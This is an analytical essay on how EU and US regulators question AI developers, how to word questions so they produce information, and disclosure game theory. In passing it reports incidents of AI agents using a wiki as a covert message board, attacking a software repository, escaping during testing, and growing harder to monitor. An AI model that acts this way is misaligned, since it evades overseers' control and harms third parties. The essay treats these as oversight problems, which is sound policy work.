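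At the same time, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Press reports differ on what this number covers. Euractiv gives it for the copyright questions alone, while Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) give it for all the requests together. Both can be true if nearly every recipient got the copyright questions and a smaller group also got the safety questions, which would fit Mätzler's description. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, spoke in September of two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency, so the August letters are best counted as one round with two strands.

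OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not receive the August safety questions. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the Commission would not confirm that either company had received a formal request.

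The list of incidents grew in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report from the company. Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived. On 11 September outside researchers described an attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The number of incidents, which officials might have thought settled in August, was again uncertain.

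By 12 October Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of formal requests. According to Inside IT, she added that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Stanciuc writes that the letters to the two American companies date from October. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), by Luca Bertuzzi, described the investigation as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin's summary of his report adds that the office judged the voluntary documents insufficient and then sent its requests. She does not identify the documents, but they are unlikely to be the incident reports, because the Act makes those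 compulsory. They could be anything from internal test records to copies of published reports, so the episode shows little about which kinds of voluntary disclosure are insufficient.

A further set of questions became public in November. According to an article from the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

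The table shows what was new at each stage.

| When | Recipients | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August, safety strand | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring of use |
| Late August, copyright strand | More than 30 companies | Compliance with copyright rules |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic | What happened in the breaches, and whether they affected organisations in the EU |
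| Reported in November | OpenAI and Anthropic | The total number of incidents, later changes in practice, and whether newer models are harder to monitor |

The last two rows may describe a single round. Bloomberg's account of the October letters and Rapporteur's account of the later questions both include the effect on the EU, and Bloomberg mentions no letters after October. But Rapporteur wrote of "additional" information, which suggests that the Commission had read some answers and wanted more. The sources establish rounds in August and October, and a third in November is plausible but unconfirmed.

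It is also unclear whether the August letters asked about containment. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the first requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, but she had not mentioned this when she described the requests in August. Either the August letters already contained the question and she mentioned it only once it had become topical, or she was describing newer letters.

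Even so, the questions became more specific. In August the Commission asked how companies normally work, which is roughly what a form would ask. In the autumn it asked two companies about particular events and then about what they had changed as a result. The Commission went from its first letters to the question about harder-to-monitor models in three months at most, while revisions of the EU's safety chapter are about two years apart.

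The process was also slow when measured from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach. More than four months later, in early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials were "currently assessing the replies received" from both companies. Apart from Mätzler's article, the public descriptions of the letters come from officials' remarks and press reports, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the companies revealed much in their replies that they had not already published.

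### When a company does not answer

If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and according to Euractiv the company risks a fine if it does not answer that one either. The title "Simple request for information" also suggests that the first letter is optional, because under EU competition law a company can decline to answer a simple request without being fined but must answer a request made by formal decision. The AI Act does not make this distinction. It obliges providers to supply whatever the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, so a company that treated the first letter as optional would be taking a legal risk.

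Besides sending letters, the Commission can test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Regnier publicly mentioned recalls on 11 September when asked about OpenAI's agents. Before ordering such measures, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the company. The company can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding.

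The Commission must follow the procedure in its July regulation to impose a fine. Before opening proceedings, it can gather information and, in urgent cases, keep a model off the market. Once it sends the company its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to respond in writing, and officials may disregard anything that arrives late. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it later learns that it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

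As of early December the Commission had sent only requests. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission uses the full range of steps, including fines and removal from the market.

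### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 91 for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has asked AI companies more formal questions than any other US agency. It has two main ways to compel written answers.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission order companies to answer specific questions in special reports, even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to its announcement, *FTC Launches Inquiry into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* (2025), the agency wanted to know how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters,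 and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforce their age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations.

These orders work much like a one-off questionnaire, and their main result is often a public study, which can take a long time. The FTC sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. It was quicker with its study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, sending orders in January 2024 and publishing a report a year later.

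When the FTC suspects a violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony. The agency must state what conduct it is investigating and which law may apply. In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page demand to OpenAI. The FTC was investigating whether the company had treated consumers unfairly or deceptively through its handling of data or false statements that ChatGPT made about real people. It asked for complaints about such statements and for details of a March 2023 bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment information. The FTC could ask about the bug only because OpenAI had disclosed it, and only OpenAI could have provided the details.

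The FTC returned to the leading developers in 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Officials taking testimony can ask a follow-up question within seconds, while the same exchange by letter may take weeks.

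The European Commission and the FTC were thus questioning the same two companies about some of the same events in the same month, but for different purposes. The Commission has to show that its questions help it assess whether a developer manages the risks of its models, while the FTC has to connect its questions to unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. A badly designed safety monitor would interest the Commission's AI Office in its own right, but the FTC could pursue it more easily if the company had told customers that the monitor worked.

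The FTC has a more formal procedure for objections than Article 91 sets out. A company that receives a civil investigative demand normally has to discuss it with agency staff within 14 days, and can raise problems with its scope, format or deadline. Staff can agree to changes, including more time. The company can also ask the commissioners to cancel or narrow the demand, usually within 20 days, but only on grounds it has already raised with staff. This procedure brings up disputes before the deadline has passed.

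| Power | Does it require suspicion? | What if the company refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 91 request | No, but the information must help to assess compliance | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC section 6(b) order | No | Court order, and after a notice of default a penalty of less than $1,000 a day |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes | The FTC asks a federal court to order compliance |

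### Ten or more recipients

The FTC sent its companion chatbot orders to seven companies, its AI partnership orders to five and its social media orders to nine. One likely reason each number is below ten is the Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed to limit the burden of federal forms. The Act applies when a federal agency puts identical questions to ten or more persons, including companies, even if answering is voluntary.

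An agency that wants to ask ten companies the same questions must publish its plan and take public comments for 60 days. It then sends the plan to the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, and the public has another 30 days to comment. If the office approves the plan, it issues a control number that is valid for up to three years. Without a valid number, the agency cannot penalise anyone for failing to answer. Approval can take much longer than the 90 days set aside for comments. For example, the FTC proposed in autumn 2013 to study about 25 companies that buy patents mainly to demand licence fees from others, and it received approval in August 2014.

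Officials can't avoid the limit just by splitting the mailing, because the regulations count all recipients within twelve months. Five letters in January and six in September count as eleven. The regulations also presume that a survey of all or most of an industry involves ten or more persons, however few companies there are. If officials treated frontier AI as an industry of eight companies and sent seven of them the same questions, they might have to rebut that presumption.

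The exceptions make it easier to send tailored questions. The Act does not apply to an investigation of specific companies, and it exempts the FTC's civil investigative demands. The regulations also exempt questions to a single person and non-standard follow-up questions that clarify the answers to an approved survey. An agency could therefore get approval for a standard opening questionnaire and then follow up on each company's answers separately without seeking White House approval again. But a general inquiry into a whole industry needs approval, even if the agency calls it an investigation.

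As a result, federal officials can question one developer in depth fairly quickly, but a uniform questionnaire to twelve developers may take most of a year to approve. An official in a hurry has a reason to leave out the tenth company, even though it may be the one about which least is known. The Act binds only federal agencies, so it does not restrict California, New York or the European Commission, which wrote to more than 30 companies three weeks after its powers began.

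### A notification that triggers questions

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that AI developers first fill in a short form and then answer questions written by officials. President Biden had directed the department, in his 2023 executive order on AI, to collect information from developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

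Every quarter, a company would have told the bureau if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have reported acquiring a computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. In these notifications, the company would have had to report little more than the fact that the activity was taking place. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification.

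The proposal specified the subjects of the questions in advance, but not their wording. Officials could have asked about training plans, physical security and cybersecurity, who owned a model's weights (its parameters) and how the company protected them. They could also have asked about the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and about other matters of safety or national security. Companies would have known roughly what to prepare, but could not have written their answers in advance.

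Because the duty to notify began before training, it would also have covered models that stay inside the company. A company would have had only 37 days in total to give its first answers and respond to one round of clarifying questions, not counting the time officials needed to write the questions and read the answers. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. Because the proposal covered practically the whole industry, the Paperwork Reduction Act would have applied to the standard parts, but not to follow-up questions that clarified a particular company's answers.

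The department took comments until 11 October 2024. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, so companies never had to file a notification under it.

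## Drafting questions that produce information

The Commerce Department's officials would have had to write most of their own questions, as the AI Office's staff now do. Officials who write their own questions have to word each one so that a truthful answer is informative. A company that prefers to reveal little rarely needs to lie, because most loosely worded questions have a true but harmless answer. Fields on a form have the same problem, and nobody can fix a badly worded one until the next edition.

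### What each type of question brings out

A closed question offers a fixed list of answers, so an unticked box stands out. For example, the 2026 company survey for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index listed five kinds of concern that a whistleblowing policy might cover. One company ticked all of them except misleading communications to regulators and other outsiders about AI capabilities. Someone reading that company's policy without the list might have missed the gap.

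When companies give an uninformative answer to a closed question, it is usually "other". When the institute asked which safeguards companies require for internal use of their models, Anthropic ticked nothing on the list and wrote that it has a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the type of harm and the use. Drafters can also cause uninformative answers by putting several claims into one option. One option in the survey's question on emergencies required a company to be able to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours and to have tested this in the past year, including on internal models. OpenAI chose "other" and described how it had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, so readers can't tell which of the conditions it met.

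Surveys can get different answers from closed questions, which list options, than from open ones. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked some voters to pick the issue that had mattered most to them from a list of five, and asked others to name it in their own words. The economy was the answer of 58% of voters given the list and 35% of those without it. Among those given the list, 8% named an issue that was not on it, compared with 43% of those who answered freely. In an experiment by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 62% of people chose "to think for themselves" from a list of things that children most need to learn, while about 5% gave that answer without a list.

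A list prompts answers that people would not have thought of, and it keeps officials from seeing whatever its drafters left out. Officials who want to know which dangers a company has considered should ask the open question first, because a company that has seen the list can repeat it. The polling results apply only partly to companies, because voters answer on the spot, while a company has weeks to prepare its answer with its lawyers.

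A number is most useful when officials also specify its denominator. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. From that sentence alone, a reader can't tell whether the flags fell from 20 to 10 or from 2,000 to 1,000. Officials would get a clearer answer by asking, "In how many of the 54,000 tasks did the monitor flag each model, and how many of those flags did a person confirm?"

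Companies can also leave out the number, or give one that means little by itself. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said this was confidential, OpenAI replied that it had multiple teams, and xAI reported a team of three and a team of one. In 2026 one company answered "10+", which could be a large or tiny share of its staff, depending on the company's size.

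Officials need open questions when they cannot list the possible answers in advance. Even a small text box beside a closed question can change the meaning of the answer. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies had released the same version of their flagship model that they had last tested for safety. Google DeepMind ticked the option for a modified model whose documentation describes every change. The tick would have misled readers without the company's comment, in which it wrote that there had been very minor changes, that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them, and that its fuller reports contain more detail.

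Companies can answer open questions and free-text fields on forms in generalities. Officials can make this harder by asking about a specific event. If they ask, "How do safety concerns affect release decisions?", the company will probably describe a committee. If they ask for the most recent release that was delayed by a safety concern, the company has to name one or admit that it can't.

When officials request an existing document, they get something the company wrote before it knew the question, so it is good evidence of what people there thought at the time. The company can reply that no such document exists, which is informative if true. It can also send far too much, or point to something already public. In its answer to the survey's question on emergencies, Anthropic ticked no boxes and referred readers to its safety framework, its compliance framework and its transparency website.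 Officials should therefore name the kind of document, the decision it concerns and the period it comes from, and ask the company to mark the relevant passage.

Officials can also ask for the reason behind a decision. A good answer identifies the alternatives and explains why the company rejected them. But a company can easily restate its decision instead of explaining it. When the institute asked Meta why it keeps its whistleblowing policy private, Meta replied that the policy is comprehensive, available to all its staff and summarised in its public code of conduct. Reasons can also change. In summer 2025 Zhipu AI said it had not published its plan for controlling human-level AI because its models had not reached that level. A year later, under its new name Z.ai, it cited the uncertainties of a fast-moving field. Both reasons may be sincere, but officials who want the company's original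 reason should ask for a record from when it made the decision.

Regulators also have to know where developers made decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that regulators should specify where they want companies to give reasons, even if they set no standard for a good reason. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers must make a value judgment, and that companies explain their choice at each point. This would turn the "why" question into a fixed template, and she notes that officials could draft a first version from public documents.

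### One question through several drafts

One of Martino Lena's examples is how OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of dangerous biology. OpenAI trains the model to refuse some risky requests, so when it refuses a test question, the testers don't know whether it could have answered. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes and describes the resulting score as a "conservative upper bound" on what the model can do.

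Suppose a regulator wanted to find this out, and the company would answer truthfully but volunteer nothing. A typical template field would be "Describe your evaluation method." The company could write that it ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, tried various prompts and supporting software to get the model's best performance, and compared most of the results with human experts' results. All of this is already in the system card, and officials would learn nothing about refusals.

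A closed question gets closer to the information officials need. If they asked, "Do you adjust capability scores for refusals?", the company would answer yes, but officials wouldn't know in which direction. A better version would offer choices: the company counts a refusal as a failure, counts it as a success, leaves the test question out of the score, or does something else. The company would tick "success". Officials would then know the rule, but only because somebody had thought of refusals when drafting the list. They still wouldn't know whether the rule made any difference.

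With follow-up questions, officials can start from less knowledge. They might notice the phrase "upper bound" in a description of the results and ask:

1. "What do you do with a question that the model refuses or only partly answers?"
2. "Who chose that rule, when, and which alternatives did they consider?"
3. "What is the score on each test under the other rule?"

The system card answers the first question and part of the second. OpenAI writes that the rule is consistent with its earlier system cards, so somebody adopted it before Astra. It also writes that without an adjustment the scores could underestimate the model, but it doesn't name the person or team that made the choice. The card answers the third question in full. OpenAI set an "indicative threshold" for each test, based on how well experts do.

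| Test | Threshold | Score without credit for refusals | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

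The rule decides the result on only one test, which covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory. The two scores on that test are equivalent to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so OpenAI gave credit for 16 questions that the model had not fully answered. The model would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach the threshold of 48, or 80%. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would have added about four correct answers and brought the score to 70%. Leaving out the 16 questions would have made the score 38 out of 44, or 86%. Two of these four scoring methods put Astra above the threshold, and two put it below.

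OpenAI concluded that the model scored above the threshold on three of the four tests and that it should treat the model as "High" risk in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. If OpenAI had not given credit for refusals, the model would have scored above the threshold on two. Officials could reasonably ask whether OpenAI would then have reached the same conclusion, particularly since it suspects two of the four tests have become too easy to be informative.

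The rule also affects comparisons over time, because a model that refuses more gets a higher score. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. In *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise calls the few large jumps likely artifacts of the adjustment. Officials could mistake a more cautious model for a more capable one if a form collected only the adjusted score, and they could miss a real danger if it collected only the unadjusted score.

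A careful reader of the answers would probably also ask a fourth question, which is how a helpful-only version of Astra, without the usual refusals, scores on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions. OpenAI reports results from such a version for its tests of the higher "Critical" level, but not in its discussion of the tacit-knowledge test. Running it on the 60 questions would replace an assumption about the 16 refusals with a measurement. The result might still be inconclusive, since the helpful-only version scored slightly lower than the normal model on one of the Critical tests, at 0.35 against 0.40.

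Martino Lena describes the scoring rule as a choice about which error to prefer, overstating a model's abilities or missing them. She considers the choice defensible, but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes it from a technical matter. Her objection to how OpenAI presents the rule is fair, but OpenAI does disclose the rule, its purpose and both sets of scores, and no regulator had to demand them. OpenAI mainly leaves out who made the decision and what else they considered, which is the information a form is least likely to elicit.

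Once officials understand the rule, they can replace the follow-ups with three template fields for every developer that runs such tests: the score without credit for refusals, the score with it, and the number of refusals.

### When follow-up saves effort

Follow-up questions save work when most possible questions do not apply to a given company. Suppose each answer leads to one of four different next questions. An interviewer who goes three levels deep asks three questions, while a form that covers every path needs 21 fields (1 + 4 + 16). With a fourth level, the interviewer asks four questions and the form needs 85 fields.

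On an electronic form, the software can skip questions that don't apply, so a company need not see all 21. It answers three, as it would in an interview, but the drafters still have to write all 21 in advance and foresee every answer. In its summer 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies had tested their models by training them to excel at dangerous tasks. Companies that answered "none" skipped the next question, while the others got a list of risks to tick. Zhipu AI wrote five risks in the "other" box, four of which were already on the list. The fifth was "Political". An interviewer would have asked what that meant, but the survey had no follow-up question.

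Questioning companies separately saves less drafting as the number of companies grows. Officials who question five companies this way will write at most ten different questions: one opening question, four second questions and five third questions. With 12 companies the maximum is 17, and with 16 it is 21, the same as for the form. Follow-up also takes longer. If companies get 30 days for each answer, three rounds take at least 90 days, while a form takes 30.

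A fixed form works as well as asking questions in sequence when every question applies to every company. Officials get all the answers at once, in the same terms, so they can compare them. The fields for refusals apply to every company, as do those for a model's name, its release date and the computing power used to train it. Officials gain from asking in sequence only when an answer would change what they want to know next.

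### The AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute has asked leading AI companies largely the same questions three times, so its survey is a useful trial of closed questions. The first version, in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), had 33 questions in four sections: 15 on whistleblowing, six on outside safety testing, three on internal deployment, and nine on safety practices and teams. The next two editions added one question on whistleblowing. Most questions are multiple choice, many with a text box. Companies may skip any question, and the institute asks them not to include confidential information because it publishes the answers in full. A panel of outside experts grades the companies using these answers and public documents.

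OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in summer 2025. For the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, the institute sent out the survey on 13 October and gave companies until the end of the month. Five of the eight companies replied: the earlier three, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. In 2026, five of nine companies replied. Meta answered this time, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not.

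The survey has been most useful for establishing that a company does not do something. Companies rarely publish a statement that they lack a policy, so a reader of their documents can't tell a missing policy from an unpublished one. One closed question was whether a company has a written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if the company will not release it. In summer 2025 xAI and OpenAI ticked "no policy", and Zhipu AI ticked that it must notify a regulator. OpenAI gave the same answer in 2026, and that answer is the only thing the institute lists under OpenAI's commitments to notify governments. Google DeepMind avoided choosing between yes and no by ticking "other" and quoting its safety framework, in which it says it aims to share relevant information with authorities where this would help safety.

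The questions on internal deployment had similar results. In the winter 2025 edition, one company told the Future of Life Institute that it had no formal risk management requirements for using its models internally, which a company wouldn't normally volunteer. OpenAI reported in both that edition and the next that outside safety tests had finished only after its staff were widely using the model. In 2026 the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff widely use a model. OpenAI's answers probably contributed to that advice, although the institute doesn't say so.

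OpenAI was less forthcoming about how much testing it requires before broad internal use. Four of the answer options range from no formal requirements to the same effort as for a public release. In 2025 OpenAI chose "other" and referred to its published framework. In 2026 it chose "other" again and wrote two paragraphs about the growing risks of internal use and a system that monitors its coding agents. The second answer is more informative, but OpenAI had already described the monitoring publicly, and readers still can't tell where OpenAI falls on the scale. By contrast, the institute found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring internal use, so the panel's only evidence was Z.ai's survey answers, including that it keeps logs for at least 30 days and checks all internal use for abnormal activity.

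The institute had previously asked companies only whether they had commissioned independent outside testers. In 2026 it also asked what ties each tester had to the company, which brought out details that a yes-or-no question would have missed. OpenAI listed six organisations as having no governance ties to it, but only three of them (the American and British government institutes and METR) as having no financial ties. This implies that it has some financial relationship with the other three, Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio. OpenAI added that it does not regard the free credits it gives testers to run its models as a financial incentive. Officials who could ask follow-up questions would next ask about the size of the payments.

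The survey also has some faults common to reused forms. The 2026 version asked about each company's most capable public model but still listed the previous year's models, such as GPT-5, as examples. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered about newer ones. In the published table, OpenAI's answer on whether it released the version it had tested is about Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the institute evidently copied Google DeepMind's reply into the wrong column. More seriously, the institute cannot verify companies' answers and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

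The four companies that did not reply in 2026 received the four lowest overall scores, perhaps partly because replying counts towards the grade and gives the panel more evidence. The survey added nothing about the companies whose safety practices looked weakest, and a regulator that could compel answers would want to start with them.

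## Predicting how companies will answer

The low-scoring companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey may have been hiding something, but a company can also skip a survey because it has nothing to report or sees no benefit in replying. Since around 1980, economists have studied when silence justifies suspicion. Their models are mostly about sellers and buyers or managers and investors, but they apply to any strategic answering, meaning choosing what to say, omit or blur to influence what someone else concludes or does. Officials can use the models to predict how a company will respond to a question and whether a different question would get more information.

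### When silence counts as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the basic argument with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and cannot lie about it. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and gives the true number.

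The same reasoning works for safety tests. Suppose ten companies have tested their models and each got a different whole-number score from 1 to 10. Officials know that every company has a score, and they regulate a company more lightly the safer they think its model is. If nobody published, officials would assume the average, 5.5, for everyone, so the companies with 6 or more would publish. The remaining scores would average 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 would publish too. The last three would average 2, so the company with 3 would publish, followed by the company with 2. Only the company with 1 would stay silent, and officials could work out its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

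Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for what he calls persuasion games, and one of his examples is a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. He also finds an outcome in which the reader ignores every report and the informed side says nothing useful. He dismisses this outcome as unnatural because a buyer would do better to read the reports. It is easier to imagine this happening when a regulator has too few staff to read the forms it collects.

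Unravelling depends on several assumptions:

- Officials can check what a company discloses, at little or no cost.
- The company can leave things out but cannot lie, or the penalty for lying is large enough to stop it.
- Officials know that the company has the evidence.
- Disclosure costs the company nothing, apart from the effect of bad news on what officials think of it.
- Officials assume the worst that is consistent with the answer.

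Milgrom points out that the third assumption is strong, because it in effect requires officials to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers readers who can take in only some of the evidence. If a company has ten test results and officials can absorb three, it reports the best three. Suppose these are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ten scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. An official who averages the three would score the model at 0.88. A more careful official would realise that the other seven are at most 0.80, expect them to average about 0.40, and estimate the overall average at about 0.55. But officials can make this correction only if they know there were ten tests.

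### When the company may have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it would move the share price but not hurt the business. His explanation is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can stay silent and be taken for someone who has none.

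Suppose a model's true safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and there is a probability p that the company has tested it. The test shows the exact value. A company that has not tested can only stay silent. A company that has tested publishes the result only if it is above x, the level of safety officials would assume from silence.

Officials who receive no result know that either the company did not test, in which case its expected safety is 1/2, or it tested and got a result below x, in which case the average is x/2. The first possibility has probability 1 − p and the second has probability px. Their estimate is therefore

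[(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px].

A company whose result is exactly x must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate must equal x. Multiplying out gives

(p/2)x² + (1 − p)x − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

The table shows the solution for several values of p, and what would happen on average among 100 companies.

| Chance of having tested (p) | Threshold (x) | Companies that did not test | Companies that hide a result | Companies that publish |
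|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 10 | 22 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When the share of companies that have run a test (p) rises from 0.5 to 0.9, about the same number hide their results, but they make up about 68% of the silent companies instead of 29%. Officials should therefore be more suspicious of silence about a test that nearly every company runs. Even when 99 companies in 100 have run the test, nine can hide their results because officials can't distinguish them from the one that hasn't run it.

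A closed question can separate companies that are hiding a result from those that did not test. Suppose officials ask, "Did you run this test?", and punish false answers heavily enough that nobody lies. At p = 0.5, the 50 companies that did not test say no, and officials estimate their safety at 0.5 instead of 0.41. The 21 that were hiding a result have to say yes, so officials know that they have evidence. The unravelling argument then applies, and they disclose. Refusing to answer would not help them, because companies that had not tested would readily say no, so officials would infer that those refusing had tested. The question has to name the test precisely, or a company that ran a slightly different test could truthfully say no.

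Officials may also learn about a test from an employee or an outside evaluator. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. In the example with p = 0.5, if officials have an even chance of finding out whether a silent company tested, and the company cannot then change its answer, the threshold drops from 0.41 to 0.28, and about 14 companies in 100 hide a result instead of 21. But if officials accept late disclosures without penalty, a company could wait until they found out and disclose only then, so the chance of being found out would not change its behaviour.

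### Why a good question can discourage testing

So far the chance of testing has been fixed, but companies choose whether to test. At p = 0.5, before officials ask the question, a company that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Its estimate averages 0.586 if it tests and 0.414 if it doesn't, so testing raises the estimate by 0.172 on average. Once officials ask whether it ran the test, it can no longer hide a bad result. Its expected estimate is then 0.5 whether or not it tests, and the test costs money.

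The incentive is worse if officials act only when their estimate falls below some limit, say 0.3. Their estimate for a company that has not tested is 0.5, so they leave it alone, while a company that tests has a 30% chance of a result that makes them act. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, reaches a related conclusion in a model where the informed side must first spend resources to learn something. It does not spend them on information it would withhold, so it studies the matter in less detail.

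Developers have other reasons to test, since they want to sell a product that works and may care about safety for its own sake. The effect would probably be strongest on optional work, such as one more search of old records or a test designed to catch a model deceiving its monitors. Officials can restore the incentive by requiring the test, or by treating an untested model as riskier than average. If they rate every untested model at 0.3, for example, a company gains 0.2 on average by testing and disclosing. That is easier to justify for a cheap, well-established test than for one a company would have to invent.

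### Vague answers to questions that nobody can check

Officials cannot check everything a company tells them. For example, a company might say how likely it thinks its next model is to resist human control, and no document would prove that this is its real opinion. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies such unverifiable statements, often called cheap talk. In its model, a sender knows something the receiver doesn't, and the two want somewhat different things. The sender ends up dividing the possible facts into ranges and reporting, in effect, only which range the truth falls in. The original proof contained some errors, but the theorem is correct according to *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021).

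Suppose again that safety lies anywhere from 0 to 1. Officials want an accurate estimate, while the company wants them to believe that its model is 0.1 safer than it is, but no more than that, perhaps because a serious accident would hurt it too. If officials took exact figures at face value, the company would add 0.1 to every figure, so officials could not keep believing them. The company can credibly convey only whether its safety is below or above 0.3. Officials then estimate 0.15 if the answer is "below" and 0.65 if it is "above". A company at exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from the two estimates, so it has no preference between the answers. Companies below 0.3 prefer the lower estimate and companies above it prefer the higher one, so they all answer honestly.

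The company can credibly say more when its interests are closer to the officials'. If it wants to overstate its safety by only 0.02, it can credibly distinguish five ranges. With a gap of 0.25 or more, officials learn nothing from what it says. They also learn nothing if the company always wants the highest possible estimate. Grossman's seller wants this too, but his buyers can check his claim by counting the apples.

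So a company that gives a vague answer, such as calling a risk "low", may be saying as much as officials could believe rather than evading the question. Requiring a probability to two decimal places would not make the answer more informative. Officials learn more by asking about records, which they can check, or by narrowing the gap between their interests and the company's. For example, a company has less reason to play down a near miss if officials respond to an honest report with questions instead of an immediate fine.

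Companies can lie to a regulator, but they risk a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies cases between those where people cannot lie and those where they can lie without penalty. In these cases people routinely exaggerate, and a reader who expects this discounts every claim. The European Union fines companies for misleading answers to formal requests, so these requests fall somewhere in this range. The fines deter companies from giving a false count of incidents, which records could disprove, much more than from giving a rosy description of their safety culture.

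### Questions that teach the answer

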